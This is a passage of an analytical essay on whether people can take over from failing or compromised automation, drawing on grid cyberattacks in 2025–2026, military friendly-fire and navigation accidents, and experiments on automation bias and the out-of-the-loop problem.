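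CERT Polska calculated that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The day was cold, with snowstorms, so crews would have found it harder to travel by road than Ukrainian crews did in 2015. In two cases the intruders also disabled protective relays, which is potentially more serious than losing remote control because a farm without working protection may stay connected to a short circuit.

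Nobody had to take over from the automation at these farms, because the inverters and turbine controllers kept working on their own. That could become a problem if the grid operator needed a farm to reduce its output and could only do so by sending someone to an unstaffed substation. It would be worse during a grid restart, when such plants can disturb a small electrical island, as they did in Spain in 2025.

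On the same day, intruders also attacked two combined heat and power plants. At the larger one, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software automatically detected and blocked the attempt to destroy data. This shows that stopping an attack does not always require a person.

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs the morning:

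- At about 5:30, the intruder became active in the plant's network.
- At about 7:00, a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity.
- At about 7:30, staff began the recovery. They reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded their programs from backup copies.
- At about 10:10, the intruder left.

For two hours and 40 minutes, the staff were repairing the system without knowing that someone else could still damage it. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so the company assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day.

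The recovery worked anyway. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The water in a district heating network stays warm for a while, so a heating plant usually has more time to recover than a power grid. But if the intruder had stopped the controllers again at 9:00, the staff would have had to start over and might have blamed the contractors again.

The plant's staff restarted the automation rather than turning the turbine by hand, and their most important tool was a good copy of the controllers' programs. A plant that keeps its only copy on the same network could lose it in the attack. The factory reset also erased the controllers' logs, which Siemens confirmed were unrecoverable, and the investigation took more than three months. The staff had good reason to put heating first, but a quick restart can destroy evidence of whether the intruder left anything behind.

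### Attacks in 2026

In July 2026 a British power plant was offline for four days after a cyberattack, with no noticeable effect on the national supply. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) relies on The Telegraph's unnamed sources for the length of the outage. Energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name.

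Four days is much longer than the Ukrainian outages, but customers didn't notice because other power stations replaced the lost output. A grid operator can cover for a small plant without knowing how to run it by hand. This works less well if several plants fail together, as they did in Britain in August 2019. How the plant's staff got it running again after the four days is not public.

Around the same time, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. Help Net Security doesn't say whether the utilities lost service or whether staff ran the pumps and valves by hand. A full water tower can supply a small town for some hours without any control system, so uninterrupted service would not be evidence that staff had successfully run the system by hand.

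The blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, which happened while American special forces were seizing President Nicolás Maduro, is harder still to interpret. *Hacking the Grid* (Zonouz, 2026) attributes the blackout to manipulation of the grid's control systems, not bombs or cut power lines. The cause is disputed, however, and the article includes no evidence from the Venezuelan grid to settle it. It also doesn't describe how power was restored, so even if a cyberattack were proven, the case would show little about manual recovery.

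Combining a cyberattack with missile strikes could make recovery by hand harder, because crews would have to drive to sites that are under attack. In a later Ukrainian case, hackers probably tripped a substation's breakers and caused an outage during mass missile strikes across the country, according to SecurityWeek.

### Why false readings are worse than lost ones

Zonouz and colleagues have shown that malicious software can display normal values to a control room while the equipment is in trouble. In Ukraine in 2015, the operators knew at once that something was wrong because they saw the breakers open, and they also knew when they later lost their screens. Their success therefore doesn't show how they would have coped with false readings that looked normal.

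Operators usually phone somebody when their screens go blank, but they have no reason to when the screens falsely show normal voltages. They may even dismiss callers who report a problem, as operators in Ohio did in 2003, when their information was out of date rather than falsified. An operator who sees an overload that doesn't exist may also override the system by hand and disconnect customers to relieve it, causing a blackout.

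False readings take more work to correct than missing ones, even after operators discover the problem. Suppose a control room gets one important reading from each of 300 substations. If five readings are missing, crews have to visit five substations, but if five are false and nobody knows which, they may have to visit all 300. Ten crews that each make six visits a day could check the five missing readings in a morning, but would need five days to check every substation.

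Software can often pick out a single reading that doesn't fit, because the power that enters one end of a line has to come out at the other, apart from small losses. This check is much weaker if someone has falsified several readings so that they agree with one another. Operators then need information that doesn't pass through the same electronics, such as a report from a worker who looks at the mechanical open-or-closed indicator on a breaker or tests a line with a portable voltage detector.

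Manual switching based on wrong information also endangers crews. If control room operators mistakenly believe a line is clear, a worker who closes its breaker may energise a short circuit or a line that a colleague is repairing.

After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised operators to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". One response is to deliberately stop part of the service. Lee and Conway suggest that a utility might disconnect a line or reduce a generator's output when it detects manipulation, as some utilities already do when wildfire risk is high. The operators would also halt planned maintenance until they had verified the equipment. This protects the equipment and the crews, but it requires someone with the authority to cut off customers on a suspicion.

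Weapon crews have fewer ways to check, since a Patriot crew can't send a worker with a voltage detector to look at a missile.

### AI, new flaws and hurried repairs

AI can find flaws in software faster than people can, which helps both attackers and the companies that want to fix the flaws first. It may also weaken the accidental protection that grids have long had from differences between sites. Lee and Conway argue that these differences used to force attackers to tailor their work to each site, and that this protection is shrinking as utilities standardise their equipment. If AI makes the tailoring easier, the remaining differences will protect utilities less.

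Every fix that defenders make also changes a working system. In November 2026, within a single week, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that month that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that this patching can cause faults. The director of national intelligence blamed it for the National Security Agency's outage. The evidence that patching caused the other outages is weaker. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, and the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

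A control room could have the same problem. Suppose a utility installs 100 patches a year on its control software, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a software outage. The utility can expect one outage every two years. If flaws found by AI double the number of patches, and shorter testing doubles the risk of each, the utility can expect two a year. Most would probably be harmless on a healthy grid, but one could coincide with a storm.

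Patching also brings less benefit in operational technology than in an office. Dragos, the company that Lee heads, found that 64% of patches for industrial control systems did not eliminate the risk, because the components were insecure by design. Dragos sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in showing that patches aren't enough, though Lee and Conway still recommend installing them. A utility can reasonably leave a patch that removes little risk until the next planned maintenance, and rush only the patches that close a route an attacker could use.

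A grid operator that has to patch quickly can still avoid patching both control rooms on the same day. Staff can patch the backup first, run the grid from it for a few days, and then patch the main control room. If the patch is faulty, they can return to the main system, which still works. The main control room still has the flaw during those days, so this is a poor choice if attackers are already exploiting that flaw.

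## Military accidents involving automated control

Armed forces mostly investigate their own accidents and decide how much to publish. In the inquiries that are public, people fail to override a system for four main reasons, and most accidents involve more than one of them. The crew may not know that they need to override it, or may think they already have. There may be no override that could help. Or a person may have made the harmful decision, so that stopping the automation would not have been enough.

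### A Tornado on its way home

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries. It gives this sequence:

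1. The Patriot's computer compared the Tornado's flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria covered the many types in use around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado coming down to land met them.
2. The battery sent its electronic identification challenge. The Tornado didn't reply, because the transponder that should have answered had a fault, probably in the power supply. Nothing in the cockpit warned the crew.
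3. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew could have overridden the system by holding fire, and this would probably have worked. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their drills covered generic threats rather than false alarms. FlightGlobal calls the crew newly trained, which is compatible with the inquiry's description of them as fully trained.

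The crew also had few other ways to check what the screen showed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. No one had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry lists the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered that challenge either.

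### How rare missiles make alarms less reliable

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that the conditions were unusual. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

If the software recognises every real missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it produces nine correct alarms and about two false ones over the whole war, so nearly a fifth of its alarms are wrong. If it mistakes one flight in 2,000, it produces about 20 false alarms, and roughly 70% of all its alarms are wrong. Software that classifies almost every aircraft correctly can therefore still give the crew mostly false alarms.

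Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in the war. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory study put friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of 11. By these figures, the Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that Patriot crews fired at during the war.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It wanted operators to have more control, along with new displays and training. An Army briefing from 2003 went further and recommended running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

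The people who shot down the Tornado already controlled the decision to fire, so more control would not have been enough to prevent the accident. They needed better information. The electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that this never led to a lasting repair. The British recommendations included a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a test of each aircraft's transponder after take-off.

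### Crews who thought they had control

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk on 2 April 2003. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. This time the Patriot's computer had reported a ballistic missile. The system was in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby setting kept it from firing. In Paul Scharre's account, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready while the staff were still dealing with the alarm, and the system fired without further orders.

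The people involved believed that a human decision still lay between them and a launch. In fact they had just made it.

Similar confusion led to a collision before dawn on 21 August 2017, as the destroyer USS John S. McCain approached the Singapore Strait. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed on a touchscreen, and told a second sailor to take over the throttles at the next console. While transferring the throttles, the helmsman unknowingly transferred the steering too.

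The helmsman then reported that the ship had lost steering, although the steering was working at the console beside him. The rudder had returned to center, and because the ship had needed a little right rudder to stay on course, it began to turn left. The crew tried to slow down, but the throttles for the two propellers were no longer linked, so at first only the left propeller slowed. This turned the ship further left, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The two ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten American sailors died.

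The McCain had several working overrides, including a steering compartment at the stern, and control passed between stations more than once in those three minutes, but the crew had no clear indication of which station had it. The steering system was also in a backup manual mode, which allowed one console to take the steering without the other's agreement. The safety board listed this as a contributing cause. A crew that chooses a more manual mode for more direct control may therefore lose a safeguard that the computer provided.

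The Navy's later decision to replace touchscreen throttles with physical ones addresses part of the problem. Two levers side by side show at a glance whether both engines have the same setting. But physical throttles wouldn't have prevented the accidental transfer of steering, and the safety board mainly blamed training and the Navy's oversight.

The New Zealand navy lost HMNZS Manawanui in October 2024 because the crew thought they were steering by hand. The ship was surveying a reef off Samoa with 75 people on board. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the crew should have disengaged the autopilot but did not realise it was still on. As the ship headed towards land, they tried to turn it with the controls for its azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to steer. gCaptain reports that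 these controls had no effect while the autopilot was engaged.

The crew of HMNZS Manawanui wrongly concluded that the ship's thrusters had failed. ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reports that they didn't check whether the ship was under manual control. It ran onto a Samoan reef and sank the next day, but everyone survived. Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk* gives its speed as 11 knots, or about 340 metres a minute, which left the crew little time to correct their mistake.

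The crew could have prevented the accident by turning off the autopilot early, but they didn't identify the problem in time. Designers could make an autopilot switch itself off as soon as someone moves the manual controls, but control can then transfer unintentionally, as the McCain accident shows. An alarm that sounds when a sailor moves a disconnected control would avoid both problems, as long as it isn't one of dozens of alarms.

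The final inquiry added 12 contributing factors, including training, supervision and haste. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the head of the navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, described a gap between "work as imagined and work as done". Utilities that have never practised their restoration plans have the same gap.

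### An aircraft that behaved as if it had landed

On 28 January 2025, an American F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska because its flight-control software operated as if the plane were on the ground. The US Air Force's accident board traced the fault to water that had frozen in the landing gear's hydraulic fluid.

After take-off the nose wheel jammed at an angle. The pilot circled for nearly an hour while discussing the problem with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, and then twice touched the wheels to the runway to try to straighten the nose wheel. After the second attempt, ice kept the main landing gear from extending fully. Sensors in the gear then indicated that the aircraft's weight was on its wheels, so the software switched to its settings for moving on the ground, and the aircraft became uncontrollable.

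When the pilot ejected, the F-35's nose was 30 to 40 degrees up and the aircraft was banking 38 degrees to the left, according to The War Zone's *Dramatic F-35 Crash At Alaskan Air Base Caused By Iced-Up Landing Gear*. The aircraft then stalled and fell. The pilot had only minor injuries.

No override could have saved the aircraft in those last seconds. The F-35 has no mechanical link to its control surfaces, so the pilot's commands went through the same software that was using the wrong settings. A switch to force the flight settings back on might have helped in theory, but the pilot would have had to diagnose a sensor fault while the aircraft was pitching up close to the ground. Software that compares the wheel sensors' readings with altitude and airspeed could detect the contradiction much faster than a pilot.

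The human decision that mattered came earlier, during the conference call. Lockheed Martin had warned in 2024 that these sensors could cause problems in extreme cold. The accident board thought that if the people on the call had consulted the warning, they would probably have advised a normal landing or a planned ejection instead of a second touch on the runway. People may be able to override the automation in an aircraft like this only by keeping the aircraft out of situations that the automation will misclassify.

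Another F-35A crashed in October 2022 while landing at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Air Combat Command's *ACC Releases Accident Investigation Board results for Oct. crash* describes a slight rumbling caused by turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The turbulence caused errors in the software's airspeed and direction data, and the pilot could not recover control and ejected. The two accidents had different physical causes, but in both the software was flying the aircraft on false measurements, and the pilot had no way to fly it without the software.

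The public account of the Alaska accident is deliberately incomplete. Aerossurance's *Cold Comfort Conference Call* explains that the Air Force also convenes a separate safety board after a crash and doesn't release its report. If that board examined how the software determines that the aircraft has landed, its findings aren't public.

### When the human decision was the error

In the deadliest of these accidents, the screens showed correct data and a person made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

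Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry compared the crew's statements with tapes from the ship's Aegis system. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The crew had told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The first mistake was probably attributing another aircraft's identification code to the airliner. A sailor asked the system for the airliner's identity and got a military reply, most likely from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the search window was still over the airport after the airliner had moved on. After someone said "F-14", others interpreted the later readings to fit. Fogarty's report attributes this to stress and an unconscious distortion of the data.

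The display made the mistake easier. Aegis showed altitude as a number on small screens and didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to remember one reading and compare it with the next during a gun battle. The inquiry recommended showing altitude on the large screens. It is therefore a little unfair to blame only the crew, even though the system's data were right.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, far longer than the Patriot crew in Kuwait had. No automatic mode forced the decision, and the captain could have held fire at any point. The case is evidence that keeping a human in the loop is not always enough to prevent such accidents.

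The tapes make the technical record unusually good, but the Navy's account of the context is less reliable because it was investigating itself. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer in 1988, acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which the published report had not made clear.

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake with much worse data. It was responsible for the air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, American aircraft had struck Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and missiles. The Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier, mistaking them for cruise missiles. One of its missiles destroyed a jet after the crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

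Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe what the crew had to work with:

- The data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening.
- The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know that it wasn't working.
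- The ship had limited its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.
- Observers on the ship believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

The Navy's investigators still put most of the blame on the captain. They found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that others in the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent it. But they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The accident therefore resembles both the Tornado and Vincennes accidents.

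Other people could have overruled the captain. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", and staff on the carrier saw that the supposed missile was a friendly aircraft. The carrier's officer on watch could have ordered the Gettysburg to hold fire or break off an attack already under way, but gave no such order for almost five minutes. The second shot came about a minute after the first, and the investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

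Crews need to practice together before a junior officer will interrupt a captain in battle, and the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy has since added training and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials said the identification fault also affected ships other than cruisers, so other ships had been fighting with it too.

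The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the 152-page inquiry. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor training, backup and cohesion as the causes but omits the faulty identification equipment. Someone who read only the press release would think the accident was a purely human failure.

### The 2026 cases are still open

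During the war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences without naming a weapon. A day later, people familiar with the case said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

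Without a published inquiry, outsiders cannot tell whether a Kuwaiti pilot or a ground-based missile battery fired. If a pilot fired, the accident was probably a failure of human identification. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly signal is supposed to identify the other aircraft by sight. If a missile battery fired, the accident would raise the same questions about automatic classification as the Patriot cases.

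An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later the US military said that another American aircraft had hit it through "incorrect targeting" (Associated Press, *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft*, 2026). The pilot ejected and was in good condition. One official said that a second F-16 may have locked onto the jet by mistake while it was chasing an Iranian cruise missile (Anews, *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash*, 2026, citing The New York Times). The full investigation has only begun, and this explanation may change, as the Kuwaiti one did.

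### People who stopped a wrong system

The best-known successful override, which is poorly documented, took place on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews he said he had reached this conclusion because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

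The Soviet Union kept the event secret until the 1990s, when a retired general described it publicly. Most of the details rest on Petrov's memory, and no published inquiry like Fogarty's exists to compare them with. How close the world came to war is also uncertain, because Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, not to launch missiles, and other people would have had to believe the alarm too. Even so, he had a minute or two to judge a system that kept reporting an attack, and he correctly decided that the alarm was false.

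American false alarms are better documented. In November 1979, test data appeared on live warning screens as a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip generated false counts of incoming missiles. Officers checked the warnings against data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on the failures in 1980, and GAO examined them in 1981.

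Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, these officers had a second source of information that didn't pass through the failed computer. Hart and Goldwater also counted 147 conferences that officers held in the 18 months to June 1980 to decide whether a possible threat was real. None led to a launch. That is a good record, but if each conference was an independent test, 147 successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2% per alarm, which would be far too high when a failure could mean nuclear war.

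Some successes occur during accidents. In 1988 the frigate USS Sides was near the Vincennes and tracked the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The Sides's captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged it no threat. In 2024 the Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it. News accounts of the inquiry each cover this in about a sentence.

Some events are hard to classify as successes or failures. During the 2003 war, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile. Nobody on the ground was hurt. The Defense Science Board lists this as a third friendly-fire incident, but Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot "did the right thing". The pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one, and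 that mistake may have interrupted an error by the Patriot.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500, but an estimate based on only two events is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the rate between one in 170,000 and one in 5,700. This range assumes that the accidents were independent, although both Patriot batteries used the same software and style of training. Many of the 41,000 flights may also never have come near a Patriot battery, in which case the risk to those that did was higher.

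As with blackouts, published inquiries mostly cover cases in which nobody stopped the mistake in time. Near misses would give a larger sample, but armed forces rarely publish them. After the F-16 crash in December 2026, a US official told CNN that near friendly-fire incidents "have been common" in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*.

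Accident inquiries also leave out the harm that automation prevents. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Nobody knows how many people the missiles would have killed, or how many missiles a crew working manually would have intercepted. If slower manual firing had let one missile through to a crowded camp, it could have killed more people than the two shootdowns, in which three airmen died.

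The death tolls don't show that automation is safer either. The crew of the Vincennes killed 290 people and the two Patriot batteries killed three, but an airliner carries more people than a fighter. A fair comparison would need the number of aircraft and missiles that crews assessed in each operating mode and how often they were wrong, including when nobody fired. No armed force publishes those figures.

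## Experiments and exercises: can people take over?

Someone who watches a machine do a job well for years gets no practice at doing it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, built an argument on this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and researchers still start from it. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants and draws on existing research, not a new experiment.

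Designers automate what they can, the argument goes, and leave people to monitor the automation and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skills that fade without use, especially judging the size and timing of corrections. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, unable to tell whether the oscillations come from the fault or from their own corrections.

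Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, which takes time to form. Bainbridge notes that some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation.

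Watching the plant is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarms stop working. Twenty years later, the operators in Ohio didn't notice that theirs had stopped.

Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely step in. If an average control room loses its software once every two years, as NERC's outage figures suggest, and five crews share the shifts, each crew goes through such an outage about once in ten years.

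American grids still have operators with older skills. According to Anderson and colleagues, control-room operators there generally come from line and substation crews or from running power plants on navy ships and submarines. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have them. This could happen on grids too, as new field workers spend their careers in digital substations. Even experienced operators depend on software for some judgments. They know that connecting a capacitor will raise the local voltage, but they find it hard to estimate by how much when the grid is in an unusual state, which is quite likely when its control software has just failed.

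### What happens when the automation fails

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people notice a fault sooner when controlling a system or watching it. According to a review by MITRE, an American research organisation, work from 1977 seemed to favour automatic control, but in five years of experiments at the University of Illinois, people who only monitored the system were generally slower to detect a failure.

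In 1995, psychologists had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies written rules, and then made the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less of their understanding. This difficulty in taking over when automation fails is usually called the out-of-the-loop problem.

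In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people on a simulated control task. While the computer worked, people did best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. DOA stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation should improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails.

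Most of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and compared the rankings. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is roughly

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The measure runs from −1 to +1. For normal work, it averaged +0.51 over 16 experiments, so, ignoring ties, the more automated of two systems gave better results about three times out of four. For taking over by hand after a breakdown, it averaged −0.34 over nine experiments, so the more automated system gave worse results about two times out of three.

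The trade-off was much steeper when experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. The figure for taking over was −0.90, but it seems to rest on only two experiments, both from the same Berlin laboratory. In one of them, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated of three aids. This evidence is suggestive, but hardly enough for a utility to decide exactly where to stop automating.

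Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Software guided the operators through test procedures at several levels of automation. The operators handled faults no worse when the software did more, and the researchers concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

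Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulator stuck open while the software that helped the operators kept working, and it is not surprising that good software helps people deal with a stuck valve. Each version of the experiment also had only eight crews, perhaps too few to show a difference. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

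I find the objection about the valve convincing, and it matters for grids, where a control room may lose the software its operators use to deal with faults. But it doesn't make the student experiments a reliable guide to how experts perform. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks can't predict how people will perform on complex systems. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real operators in their workplaces.

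### Following bad advice

People may also fail to override automation that is running normally but is wrong. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. It includes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow the computer's bad advice.

The study *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's responses to the same events with and without a computer aid. Having the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused people to miss events. The aid modestly improved performance when it was right.

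In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested advice for controllers of the Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy was developing a version that a controller could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in the air during one strike. When a new target appeared, someone had to choose which missile to send.

The experiment used 64 engineering students and a paper mock-up of the screen. After an hour and a half of training, each student solved one problem with computer recommendations and one without. The recommendations were small circles, and darker shading meant a better match between missile and target. Half of the students also had intelligence that the computer could not use and that made its top recommendation wrong.

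Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. Overall, the recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy, but students who received a wrong one gave more wrong answers than those who received a right one (p = 0.024). That difference may not be due to the wrong recommendation, because the students who received it also had an extra fact to work into their answer, which may have made their problem harder. The statistical test is also meant for paired answers from the same people, but the right and wrong recommendations apparently went to different people.

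The designers were still cautious. They let the software work out which missiles could reach the target, a tedious search that computers do well, but removed its recommendation about which one to use. On the ten-level scale of automation they used, the search was at level 7 and the choice was at level 1, where the computer gives no help. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are close to levels 5 and 6.

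### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a far larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

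People changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI. In the statistical model, it was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people trust AI more, and further knowledge seems to make them more careful. The differences are modest, however, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice, and the participants got only 53% of the practice questions right, barely better than chance.

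For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also been to university.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
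| Agree minus disagree that AI is more accurate than people | −7 points | +27 points |

The comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. They attribute this to the cadets' military and AI education but acknowledge that they can't prove the cause.

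The cadets were also much better at the task, which may have made them more willing to trust their own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that each extra correct answer in five practice rounds lowers the rate of switching by a little under one percentage point, so the cadets' better scores would explain only about one point of the nine-point gap between the groups. The real share may be larger, though, because five quick questions are a noisy measure of skill. The cadets may also have paid more attention, since they earned a small course bonus for taking part and their academy expects them to do what the course director asks.

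They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it usually would be. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. An army that tells its crews to trust a system, as the US Army did with Patriot, could therefore mislead even careful officers.

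The newer experiment's results are broadly consistent with the older finding that people sometimes give up a correct answer because of bad advice, and they suggest that preparation helps. They are weak evidence about how people work with current AI systems, because the "AI" was only a label on an answer the experimenters had prepared, and the cadets got no explanation and could not ask questions. A modern system can give reasons for its answer, which might help an officer catch a mistake or might make a wrong answer more persuasive. The cadets were also students aged 21 to 26, and none used a real radar screen.

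### Restarting a grid under attack

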